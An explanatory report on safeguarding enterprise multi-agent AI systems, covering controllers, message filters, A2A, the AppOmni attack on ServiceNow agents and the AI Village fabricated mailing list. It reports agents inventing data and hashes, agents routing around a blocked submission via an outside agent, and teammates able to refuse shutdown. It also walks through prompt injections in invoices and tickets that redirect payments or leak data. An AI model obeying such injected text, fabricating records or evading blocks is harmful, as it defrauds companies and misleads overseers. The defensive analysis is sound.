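# Safeguards for enterprise systems of several AI agents: controllers, message filters and checks by a second model

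## Agents, controllers, messages and checks

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on connected tasks and can affect one another's actions or information. Companies use such systems for office work that already involves several employees, such as paying suppliers or answering customers. One agent's mistake, or a hostile instruction it picks up, can spread to the others, which is a problem that a single agent does not have. A company can respond by putting one agent in charge of assigning all the work, by inspecting the messages between agents, or by having a second, differently built model check the most important results. Many companies will want some combination of these safeguards.

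### What an agent is, and why a company would use several

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. The model only produces text, which other software turns into actions, such as a database search or an email. That software then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish agents from workflows, in which software takes a language model through a fixed sequence of steps. If a finance department receives an invoice without an order number, a workflow stops or follows its preset rule, while an agent may search the mailbox for the number, write to the supplier, or guess.

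One agent could in principle do a whole job, but companies usually have several because departments automate separately and their agents then need to work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a new employee, for whom the personnel department's agent needs the IT agent to open accounts and the finance agent to set up payroll. Several agents can also work at the same time, and the company can give each one only the permissions its part requires, so the agent that reads incoming mail, for example, cannot move money.

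*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent working alone keeps the whole history of a task in one place, while agents in a team have to compress what they hold into messages. This is a disadvantage of teams, because the receiving agent lacks whatever the message leaves out.

Deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026 among the marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that Reid and colleagues consulted. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems passed a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent was active at a time. Agents could also interact without anyone planning it, by editing the same document or calendar.

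### A system that pays suppliers

A manufacturer that receives a few hundred invoices a week might use six agents to process them. One is the controller (also called an orchestrator), the top-level agent that splits a task, assigns the sub-tasks and collects the results. The other five are workers, which carry out the sub-tasks. Two workers read the invoices that arrive by email and extract the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. Two look up the supplier in the company's records and can correct those records. The last prepares payments in the banking system. All six may run on the same language model with different instructions and tools, but each running copy counts as a separate agent.

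A handoff is the transfer of a task or result from one agent to another. It can be free text, such as "invoice from Brandt looks fine, pay as usual". A structured handoff uses a fixed format with fields that software can check, such as supplier number, invoice number, amount, currency and account. Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a travel request that omits the departure airport and the class of seat. When the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. When it is a form, the two empty fields make the agent stop and ask. This protection is limited because software can reject a form with no amount far more easily than it can recognise a wrong amount.

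### Four arrangements and their links

Kim and colleagues sorted multi-agent systems into four arrangements and compared them by experiment. Independent workers never communicate, and the system combines their outputs at the end. In a controller-led system, every message goes to or from the controller. In a peer-to-peer system, agents may send messages or requests directly to one another (peer messaging). A mixed system has a controller but also allows some direct messages between workers.

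A link is a connection through which one agent can affect another. If all six agents in the payment system can message one another, each has five partners. Multiplying six by five counts every pair twice, so there are 15 links, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* agents. If five workers message only a controller, there are 5 links, or *n* − 1. The difference grows quickly as agents are added.

| Arrangement | Links among 6 agents | Links among 20 agents |
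|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | 0 | 0 |
| Controller-led | 5 | 19 |
| Mixed | more than 5, fewer than 15 | more than 19, fewer than 190 |
| Peer-to-peer, all connected | 15 | 190 |

Fewer links make inspection easier because each link needs its own log or filter. In the controller-led version, all traffic passes through a single point, where one log can record it completely. In the peer-to-peer version, a monitor on one link covers only a fifteenth of the connections, and a harmful sequence spread over four links may look harmless on each. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, give the general rule that a defence can support claims only about the interactions it monitors.

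The number of links can be misleading, though. Six agents in a line, each passing work to the next, also have 5 links, but no agent sits on every route. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file. If the five workers in the payment system all read and write to one folder, they have up to ten more links among themselves, which raises the total to as many as 15, although the design drawing shows only 5.

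Concentrating communication in the controller helps an inspector, but it also makes failures there more damaging. If the controller splits a task badly or sends part of it to the wrong worker, the error affects all the work that follows. The workers are poorly placed to notice because they generally do not see the full task, as Reid and colleagues observed in 2025. For example, a payment worker that receives "pay this invoice" cannot see the order behind it. An attacker who can influence the controller's output can reach all five workers and, through them, every permission they hold. In a peer-to-peer system, a compromised invoice reader can also reach every other agent, but its messages arrive as messages from a peer, not as assignments from the agent in charge. How much protection this provides depends on whether the receiving agents treat the two differently, which the wiring does not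 guarantee.

### How an error travels

Suppose a German supplier sends an invoice for 4.800,00 euros, where the comma marks the decimals. One of the invoice readers drops the comma and reports 480,000. A records worker correctly confirms that the supplier exists and that the bank account matches. The controller now has an amount from one worker and "supplier verified" from another, so it assigns the payment to the payment worker, which prepares a transfer of 480,000 euros.

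Only one agent made a mistake here. The others did their own tasks, and none was assigned to compare the amount with the original order. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure: a receiving agent accepts a wrong output as valid input and builds on it. The figure also looks more credible by the last step, where it appears beside the word "verified". A rule that holds any payment above 50,000 euros would have stopped the payment, but a structured handoff would not, because 480,000 is a valid entry in a field for amounts.

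When several agents share a task, finding the cause of a wrong result can be slow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a case in which several agents approve payments together, each within a limited scope. Because their logs are fragmented, investigators cannot tell which agent caused the error.

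### How a hostile instruction travels

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

In the payment system, an attacker might hide the line in an invoice, in white type on a white page, claiming that the supplier has a new bank account, that the finance department has confirmed the change, and that the record needs updating. The invoice reader includes this in its report. The controller receives the report from one of its own workers, with no sign that the request came from text written by a stranger, and assigns a records worker to change the account. The payment worker then pays the right amount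 into the attacker's account. Later payments to that supplier will also go there until someone notices, because the company's own records now contain the false account number.

No agent in this chain was hostile. Yang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an attacker's text passes through non-hostile specialist agents until it reaches one with a powerful tool. They point out that a summary or translation along the way can remove information about where a request came from. Some injected texts also include an instruction for each agent to pass them on, so that they replicate through the system.

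The records worker has become a confused deputy, an agent that uses its permissions for a requester who has none. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because it had permission to write there. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to keep them apart.

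A programmer can repair that kind of compiler, but David C argues that a language model is confusable by nature. In SQL injection, an attack on databases, text from a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the text in a way that the database never executes. They can't separate instructions from data like this in a language model, because it receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. On this view, developers can make prompt injection rarer and limit the damage, but should not expect to eliminate it. That makes authorisation checks more important. In these checks, ordinary software tests whether the rules allow an action at the moment a system attempts it. For example, the records database could refuse any change of account that lacks an employee's sign-off, whatever the controller has written.

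Honest errors and attacks therefore need separate treatment even where they follow the same route. A filter that looks for instructions will not catch a misread comma, which contains no instruction. A check that stops nine in ten honest mistakes will probably keep doing so while the invoices stay similar. The same success rate against last month's attacks is a much weaker guide to next month's, because attackers can reword a message until one version gets through.

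### What each safeguard is for

A controller that assigns all sub-tasks is meant to stop workers from giving one another work, so that an invoice reader cannot directly ask the payment worker for a transfer. A message filter is a rule, classifier or model that inspects messages between agents and may pass, alter or block them. It is meant to stop hostile instructions, and in some designs malformed or implausible data, before the next agent acts on them. In a cross-check, a second model examines the first model's output, which should stop a wrong result from taking effect even when every message along the way looked normal. The second model should be built differently because similar models may make the same mistakes, a problem known as correlated errors. Companies have most reason to pay for cross-checks on critical tasks, where failure is costly or hard to reverse, such as making a payment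 or changing a live system. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends measures similar to all three: separate agents for separate functions with strict controls on handoffs, filters for prompt injection, and a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions.

A check can fail by flagging a harmless item (a false alarm) or by letting through a harmful or wrong one (a miss). Making a check stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work when most items are harmless. Suppose the payment system's agents exchange 10,000 messages a month, ten of which carry a hostile instruction, and a filter misses one in ten hostile messages and flags one in a hundred harmless ones. The filter catches nine hostile messages but also flags about 100 harmless ones.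 The finance staff then have to read about 109 messages to find the nine, and any legitimate invoices among them are delayed until they do.

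## Controllers that assign the work at Anthropic and Microsoft

A company that puts one agent in charge of assigning work must decide how much to leave to that agent's judgement and how much to hard-code in the surrounding software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Microsoft have each described such a system. Anthropic's system answers research questions, mostly from the web, while Microsoft's answers business users' questions from company data. Both fall under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them without negotiating with others.

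### Anthropic's Research system

Research is a feature of Claude that searches the web and a user's connected documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the steps Research takes to turn a question into a report.

The controller first plans an approach and saves the plan in a separate memory. The software truncates the controller's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which could remove the plan. The controller then creates workers, usually three to five at a time, and gives each a part of the question. Each worker has its own context, which holds its assignment and search results but nothing from the other workers. The worker searches, judges the results, adjusts its next query and eventually returns condensed findings. The controller combines the findings and, if they aren't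 enough, can create more workers or change its approach. Once it has enough, it passes everything to a citation agent, which finds the places in the source documents that support the report's claims.

The citation agent matches claims to sources, but this doesn't check the quality of the sources. Early versions of Research consistently chose pages written to rank high in search results over academic papers and personal blogs. Human testers noticed this, and Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts. A controller can't easily detect a bias that all its workers share, because their reports agree.

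Anthropic found that each assignment needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. At first the controller could write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

In the invoice system described earlier, a complete assignment for a records worker might be to confirm that the bank account on an invoice matches the supplier's record (objective), return the supplier number and "match" or "no match" (format), use only the supplier database (tools), and leave the record unchanged (boundary). The boundary is useful, but it is only an instruction in the prompt, so a worker with permission to edit records could still change them.

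Duplicated searches were one of several early failures. The controller sometimes created 50 workers for a simple query, and agents searched endlessly for nonexistent sources or distracted one another with updates. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the controller's prompt that matched the number of agents and tool calls to the task: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research. Large numbers of workers can still suit large jobs, and by May 2026 Anthropic was offering a feature in which Claude runs hundreds of workers in one session for jobs such as moving a very large program to a new framework.

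### What the performance figures measure

With Claude Opus 4 as the controller and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, which a rise from 40 to 76 points would produce, but Anthropic did not publish the two scores. Anthropic's example was a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one search at a time, and failed to find the answer. The request is close to ideal for a controller because it splits into dozens of independent lookups.

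In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat. A multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. A company therefore can't use the 90.2% figure to estimate how much it would gain from the controller itself rather than from a larger token budget. The controlled comparison by Kim and colleagues is better suited to that question.

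Using several agents may improve results less with newer models. The benchmark site LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, at 84.3% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 88.5% with several agents, a relative gain of about 5%. This gain is not directly comparable with the one on the internal test, but its smaller size is consistent with the warning in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* that companies often use several agents where one would do better.

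None of these figures measures safety. Anthropic describes grading research reports for factual accuracy, accurate citations, completeness, quality of sources and efficient use of tools. A system could do well on all five and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. To test the controller as a safeguard, researchers would have to plant such instructions in pages that the workers read, then count how often they changed the controller's next assignments. Anthropic's account of Research contains no such test.

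Workers in the 2025 design could not coordinate with one another, which matters for safety. The controller also waited for each group of workers to finish before going on. Anthropic chose this to simplify coordination but treated it as a limitation. The controller could not redirect a worker that had gone wrong halfway through, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

### Microsoft's design for company data

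Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, published in October 2026, describes an assistant for business users. The assistant is a composite of several customers' systems built on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running agents, so the description is better evidence of what Microsoft recommends than of what any one customer achieved.

A user's request arrives through a company application that has already authenticated the user. The controller checks whether the request is in scope and, if so, delegates it to specialist workers. These query company data through governed tools, run code in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and draw on confidential internal knowledge. The assistant may use that knowledge to inform an answer but must not expose it directly. Ordinary access rules can't fully enforce this, because a specialist has to read the confidential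 material to use it. A later step has to judge whether the answer reveals too much.

Foundry gives every deployed agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. In the invoice system, this would let the supplier database distinguish the invoice reader from the records worker and refuse changes from the reader. If all six agents shared one account, their requests would all appear to come from the same requester. Separate identities also make it easier to trace which agent did what. The Australian Signals Directorate's case of fragmented payment logs shows that such tracing can be hard.

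Checking an agent's identity does little against a confused deputy, though, because a records agent that acts on a hidden instruction still presents its own valid identity. Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for authorisation within the application and for the business effects of the agents' actions.

Each session runs in its own sandbox, which isolates its files from other sessions. Each region also has a separate deployment with its own identity, network, configuration and monitoring data, so a bad setting in one region need not affect the rest. The second part of Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* treats each region as its own release, so the team must repeat the checks of the version, available tools and access rules for each one.

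Foundry keeps each version of an agent unchanged, but by default it sends requests to the latest one. Microsoft therefore tells teams to pin the version in use before they create a new candidate. Otherwise a controller that passed every test could start delegating to a specialist agent that nobody has tested. Microsoft also warns that the records of agents' activity contain copies of prompts, retrieved knowledge and tool results, so the logs that teams use to inspect a controller must also be protected as confidential data.

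In October 2026, Microsoft listed three parts of the design as previews, which it does not recommend for production: controls on outgoing network traffic, intervention points at tool calls and tool responses, and support for resilient long-running jobs.

### Where a controller can intervene

A controller gives a company four points at which it can limit what happens. Each point has a part that depends on the model's judgement and a part that software can enforce.

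| Control point | Model's judgement | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | How to split the task, how many workers to create, what to tell them | Permitted workers, number running at once, levels of delegation, spending |
| Permissions | Which of its available tools a worker uses | Available tools, identities, blocked commands |
| Return of results | Whether to trust a report and what to do next | The route a report takes, labels on it |
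| Stopping | Whether the work is finished, which workers to dismiss | Limits on turns, cancellation when the controller ends |

In 2025 Anthropic relied on a rule in a prompt to stop a controller from creating 50 needless workers. Its later products add limits in software. According to *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the tool runs at most 20 workers at once by default, and workers can create their own workers down to three levels. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes its platform for developers, where delegation goes only one level deep and a customer can set a budget at which large runs pause. These limits restrict the cost of a bad plan but don't improve the plan. Claude Code also has no cap on the total number of workers in a session, so a controller can start another 20 when the first 20 finish.

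The developer platform also lets the controller write a program that starts the workers in phases and passes results between them. The server then runs the program without the controller's direct involvement, and the code determines the order of work. But a model wrote that code, and the platform has no approval step before a run. A developer can tell the agent to describe its plan and wait for permission, though Anthropic points out that nothing enforces this instruction.

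**Permissions.** A Claude Code user can give a worker a fixed list of tools, so that one meant for searching cannot edit files. A small script can also inspect each command before it runs and block any that would change a database, for example. But if the user has switched off permission prompts for the main session, Claude Code switches them off for the workers too, even where a worker's definition sets stricter permissions.

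Anthropic's developer platform separates agents less than Microsoft's does. All agents in a session share a sandbox, files and stored credentials, so workers can affect one another through the files even if they never exchange a message. A developer can restrict a predefined worker by declaring only the outside services it needs. The controller can also create new workers during a session, and these get the controller's tools and services. Anthropic enables such workers by default, so a company that wants narrow permissions has to turn them off.

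**Return of results.** Every report comes back to the controller, so software can process it before the controller reads it. Claude Code adds a header stating that any instruction or claim of approval in the report comes from the worker and carries no authority from the user. It also marks text that imitates the tool's own system messages. It does not remove anything or judge whether the content is malicious, and Anthropic says that this is no substitute for restricting what a worker can reach. The controller must still decide what to believe. In the invoice example, the header would mark "the finance department has confirmed the change" as coming from a worker, but the controller could still assign the change.

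A controller that finishes, crashes or abandons a sub-task can leave workers running. Anthropic's example code, published in *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026), handles this in two ways. The controller has a tool for dismissing workers it no longer needs, but this works only if the model uses it. The program around the controller also cancels any remaining workers when the controller's run ends, even if it ends in an error. Without this automatic cancellation, a worker waiting for instructions could wake every minute, find no message and continue at the company's expense until it reached its limit of 20 turns.

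Cancelling an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. In Claude Code, a worker can leave a command running in the background after its turn ends. Microsoft's design includes jobs that outlast a single response, so it calls for cancellation that stops the work itself. If a payment run continued after the screen showed "cancelled", staff would think they had stopped it, which would be worse than having no cancel button.

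When a person stops a Claude Code worker, the software refuses the controller's later messages to that worker until the person resumes it. A new message from the controller does restart a worker that the controller itself stopped. Anthropic's decision to give a person's stop more force seems right, because the safeguard may have to work against a mistaken controller.

### Anthropic now lets workers message one another

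The workers in Research could not coordinate in June 2025, but Anthropic has since built products whose agents can. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature in which a lead agent creates teammates that message each other by name and can take tasks from a shared list without waiting for the lead to assign them. The feature was still experimental and off by default in late 2026.

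The main reason to let agents message each other directly is that a controller can be a bottleneck for information. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which the worker checking security finds a flaw that affects the worker checking the program's structure. The controller has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, and important details are often lost after several such handoffs. Anthropic also suggests teams for finding the cause of a fault, because a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, while several can try to disprove one another's. Anthropic supports both reasons with examples but no measurements, and still recommends starting with a controller for most uses.

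Peer messaging may have contributed to the newer benchmark results. Chen presents two arrangements as the source of the multi-agent results for Claude Opus 4.8, and in both the software delivers messages from any agent to any other. If the 88.5% on BrowseComp came from one of them, it is not evidence for routing all communication through a controller.

Anthropic replaced some of the lost control with rules about messages. The software tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session, not from the user. No agent can approve a permission request on the user's behalf, and an agent that was refused an action may not get around the refusal by asking a teammate. In one permission mode, a classifier reviews each message before delivery and can block it. When a user runs sessions separately, the software can deliver a message between them, hold it for the user's approval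 or refuse it.

The lead has limited authority over its team. A teammate can refuse the lead's request that it shut down. A teammate told to plan before acting sends its plan to the lead, but Anthropic's software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The protection comes instead from the ordinary permission checks, which still apply to the teammate's edits and commands. Once a user has enabled the teams feature, Claude can also form a team without being asked. Any worker it chooses to name generally starts as a teammate, and the software does not ask the user to confirm. A company that wants all work to pass through a controller would therefore need to keep the feature off, because Claude could still start teammates even if asked to use ordinary workers.

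In Microsoft's example from October 2026, the controller still delegates to the specialists. However, Foundry runs agents built with several frameworks, and Microsoft makes orchestration the customer's responsibility. Each customer apparently chooses whether specialists may also message one another.

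## Agents that message one another freely at ServiceNow and in the AI Village

Agents inside one product can message each other once the product's software can route messages to the right agent. Agents from different companies also need a common format and a way to find one another. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation took it over two months later. About a year after launch, more than 150 organisations supported it, including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, according to Zenity's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*.

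### How one agent finds another and sends it a task

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice reader receives an invoice from Brandt that has no order number, and Brandt runs an agent that answers questions about invoices. Brandt publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's skills, the web address for requests and the accepted ways of logging in. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees A2A, describes the card as one of four objects at the core of the protocol. The others are the message, the task (a unit of work with its own number and status) and the artifact (whatever the task produces).

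The invoice reader first has to find the card. If it knows Brandt's web domain, it can look for the card at a standard address there. Otherwise it needs a catalogue, and Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that A2A has no standard one. The card describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so unless the company has written its own routing table, a language model usually has to judge whether Brandt's agent is the right one to ask.

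The invoice reader then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. Brandt's agent opens a task and reports its status. The invoice reader can keep a connection open to follow the work, ask for the status now and then, or leave an address where Brandt's system can notify it. Brandt's agent returns the order number as an artifact. Neither company sees the instructions, memory or tools of the other's agent. This is by design, as the A2A specification describes the agents as potentially opaque to one another.

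### What A2A establishes about the sender

An agent card can carry a digital signature, which lets the reader confirm that the card came from the domain it names and that nobody has altered it since. This guards against a copied card in which an attacker has changed only the web address. A dishonest company can still sign its own card, and a signed card can still hide instructions in a skill's description, which goes straight into the reading agent's context. Ghumare therefore recommends treating every card as untrusted input and deciding separately whether to do business with the organisation that signed it.

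Brandt's system must in turn identify the caller. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the caller's credentials travel alongside the message, not in it, using the same login methods as other web services. Brandt's server has to verify them and check what the caller is allowed to do. A2A requires this check on every operation but lets each company set the rules.

Those rules are hard to enforce because a request has no field that names the skill to be used. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, gives the example of a message asking an agent to restart a payments service. The receiving agent infers the operation from the text. Software at the company's border could easily check "restart" against a list of permitted operations, but it receives only free text. AGNTCY proposes an optional extension that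 adds a field in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could narrow the caller's permissions but never widen them. Nobody had registered such an extension by August 2026.

Since version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, an agent can also pause a task when it needs authorisation. If the caller is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request back, until the request reaches a person who can decide. A2A doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents must not assume that an approval extends to later messages in the same task, but a company that wants a permission to expire with the task has to build that itself. This is a notable gap, because OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task at hand.

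A2A also does not solve the confused deputy problem. If a hidden line in an invoice causes the manufacturer's agent to send a harmful request, that request still arrives with the manufacturer's valid credentials.

### Agents that recruited one another at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents that can call on one another through ServiceNow's own mechanism. ServiceNow uses a separate protocol, A2A, to connect agents from outside. In late 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that an attacker could exploit the internal mechanism under its default settings.

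By default, the language models that ServiceNow offered for agents supported discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another. ServiceNow's software also automatically put agents published to the same channel, such as its standard chat assistant, into the same team and marked each newly published agent as discoverable. A company could therefore publish a harmless agent that summarises help-desk tickets and a powerful one that edits records, and connect them without anyone deciding to.

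Aaron Costello of AppOmni tested this with a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The user put an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator later had an agent process the ticket, that agent recruited a second agent that could change records, and the text of a confidential ticket ended up where the user could read it. In other tests, the agents sent data out by email or gave a user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

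By default, the agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the interaction, here the administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. Like Hardy's compiler, the system used one party's authority to carry out another's request. Every access check could pass because the administrator was allowed to read and change those records.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The reply is fair in that customers can change all the relevant settings. But AppOmni found that users often didn't realise their agents were in the same team, and customers are unlikely to remove a connection they don't know about.

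AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so its advice to buy monitoring deserves some scepticism. Its account of the defaults is more reliable because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. AppOmni showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it did. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

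AppOmni's recommendations would each have interrupted the test at a different point:

| Setting | Effect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode for tools that change records or send email | A person approves each action before it happens | Work waits for approval, and a hurried person may approve a bad action |
| Override of supervised mode kept off | Supervised tools stay supervised even if the agent also has an autonomous tool | An administrator can still turn the override on |
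| Separate teams for separate jobs | A ticket reader cannot recruit an agent that edits records | An attacker can still use any ability within the team |
| Monitoring of agents' actions and conversations | Staff can notice when an agent departs from its original task | The action may be complete before anyone responds |

The override was already off by default, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025). According to the same reference, the software automatically aborts further runs once five matching runs have updated a record within 15 minutes. This limit helps against agents stuck in a loop, but it doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one update to get a confidential ticket.

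ServiceNow has since tightened its access controls. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, wrote that since a December 2025 release customers have had to configure role masking, now called role filtering, when they set up an agent. Role filtering limits an agent to the roles its builder has approved, even when the person using it has more. If the builder of the ticket-summarising agent had approved only the role for reading ordinary tickets, the agent would not have had the administrator's full powers. The protection depends on the builder approving a narrow set of roles, and it doesn't apply to agents that run under a fixed identity of their own.

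ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) describes another change, under which nobody can use an agent in a new installation until the company grants access. Existing customers have to opt in. These access lists determine who may start an agent, not what the agent may do afterwards, and ServiceNow warns that customers confuse the two. In AppOmni's test, a legitimate administrator started the agent, so an access list that admitted administrators would not have changed the result.

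AppOmni also found a more conventional flaw in October 2025, in an interface that ServiceNow had extended to handle requests between agents. Willing (2026) explains in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* that the interface required too little proof of identity, so an outsider could have posed as any user and run agents with that user's permissions. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of the report and removed a ready-made agent for managing records. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reported that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

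ServiceNow could fix the interface by requiring stronger proof of the caller's identity, but in the ticket test the customer had to limit what an agent could do with a legitimate user's authority.

### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue long-running goals together. In mid-2025 each agent had its own computer, internet access and a memory it wrote for itself, and all of them shared a group chat that human visitors could join. In May and June their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. After some model changes, the four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

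AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though several people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

Before Sonnet created the file, the only evidence for the list was o3's claim that it existed. Sonnet made the file only in response to that claim, so it wasn't independent evidence. But an agent could now find something with the right name and number without asking o3, which probably made the claim look independently confirmed. The word "export" in the file's name also suggested that the list had once been stored somewhere else. As a result, the empty file looked like evidence that the contacts had gone missing, when it should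 have counted against the claim.

The agents' memories could make this worse. AI Village observed that the other agents tended to accept o3's statements and record them as facts. Four notes about a list then look like four independent sources, although all of them come from one claim. When the agents believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form, an organiser similarly explained that one agent had made it up and all of them had recorded it. That message appears in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a narrative written by a language model, which may contain errors. According to the timeline, o3 also reported hashes for files that did not exist. Software calculates a hash from a file's contents, so an invented one looks like technical proof that the file exists.

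Some of the agents tried to rebuild the list. Opus searched its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues it had contacted, and o3 eventually added some media outlets. In a company, this kind of repair could do more harm than leaving the file empty, because it puts real addresses under a false description. A marketing agent that found the list later might write to people who had never signed up.

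Using four models from three companies did not protect the agents from o3's invention. The agents from Anthropic and Google received it as an established fact, and none of them had the job of checking it from scratch. The incident does not show whether different models would make the same mistake when working separately.

AI Village also had no firm explanation for why this claim spread when other information did not. Gemini, for example, made a better illustration for the story than the one the agents used and emailed it to all of them, but they ignored it. AI Village found that o3 invented things more than the other models did, and all four models are now well over a year old, so the case is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this. It does show that free discussion between agents is not enough to correct a false claim, even one that is very easy to disprove.

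### Recording where a shared file came from

A company could reduce this risk by having software record the origin of every file that agents share. A useful record would state which agent created the file and when, which request led to it, where its contents came from, and whether anyone had checked them. For the mailing list, the record would have shown that Sonnet created the file at o3's request, with no source and no contents. An agent that opened the file could then have traced it to the original claim instead of treating it as confirmation of that claim.

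The software has to write this record, because an agent that invents a mailing list could also invent its origin. A file system can establish a file's size, time, creator and hash without a language model. The source of the contents is harder to establish. Software can log that an agent downloaded a spreadsheet just before it created a file, but it can't always determine whether the names in the file came from that spreadsheet.

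A2A provides part of such a record, because every artifact belongs to a numbered task. An agent can easily lose that link by saving the artifact to a shared folder under a new name. According to the law firm Reed Smith, official guidance on agents suggests merging the logs of individual agents into one readable log for the whole system and considering which of the agents' artifacts are available for reporting. This would help an investigator afterwards, but the agents need the information while they work.

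Storing a file's origin somewhere is unlikely to be enough. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village agents keep exhaustive records but don't go back to them. The software should therefore show the origin whenever an agent opens the file, or block the use of unsourced files for critical tasks. Neither measure would establish that the file's contents are true.

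### What free messaging offers

A company that forbids its agents to message one another gives up some advantages. ServiceNow's agents can help one another with a request nobody planned for, without a developer first building a workflow that connects them. This saves a lot of design effort when the categories of work change every month.

Work can also continue when one agent is stuck. Shortly before the event, the Village agents needed a person to host it. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and Sonnet posted a request on Twitter, where a volunteer answered first. Nobody had to assign either attempt, whereas a single controller would have had to initiate both. The agents duplicated some effort, but the event went ahead on 18 June with 23 people in a San Francisco park. These examples only illustrate the benefit, but the comparison by Kim and colleagues measures it.

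The strongest reason for direct messages is that work crosses company boundaries. Neither Brandt nor the manufacturer would let the other's controller assign tasks to its staff or agents. When companies in this position agree on shared rules, Reid and colleagues call the arrangement federated governance. No company can then change the whole system by itself, and some failures are ones that no single company's controls can address. A manufacturer can still use a controller internally and let only that agent exchange messages with suppliers, but the controller remains a peer of the suppliers' agents.

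Agents can also get round a restriction with help from outside. In a later project, the Village agents talked with more than 15 outside agents over A2A. After their own attempts to submit a comment on government policy were blocked, an outside agent helped them submit it, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!*. That is good teamwork if the obstacle was a broken form, but it would have defeated a company's control if the company had blocked the submission on purpose.

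### Would a controller have prevented either failure?

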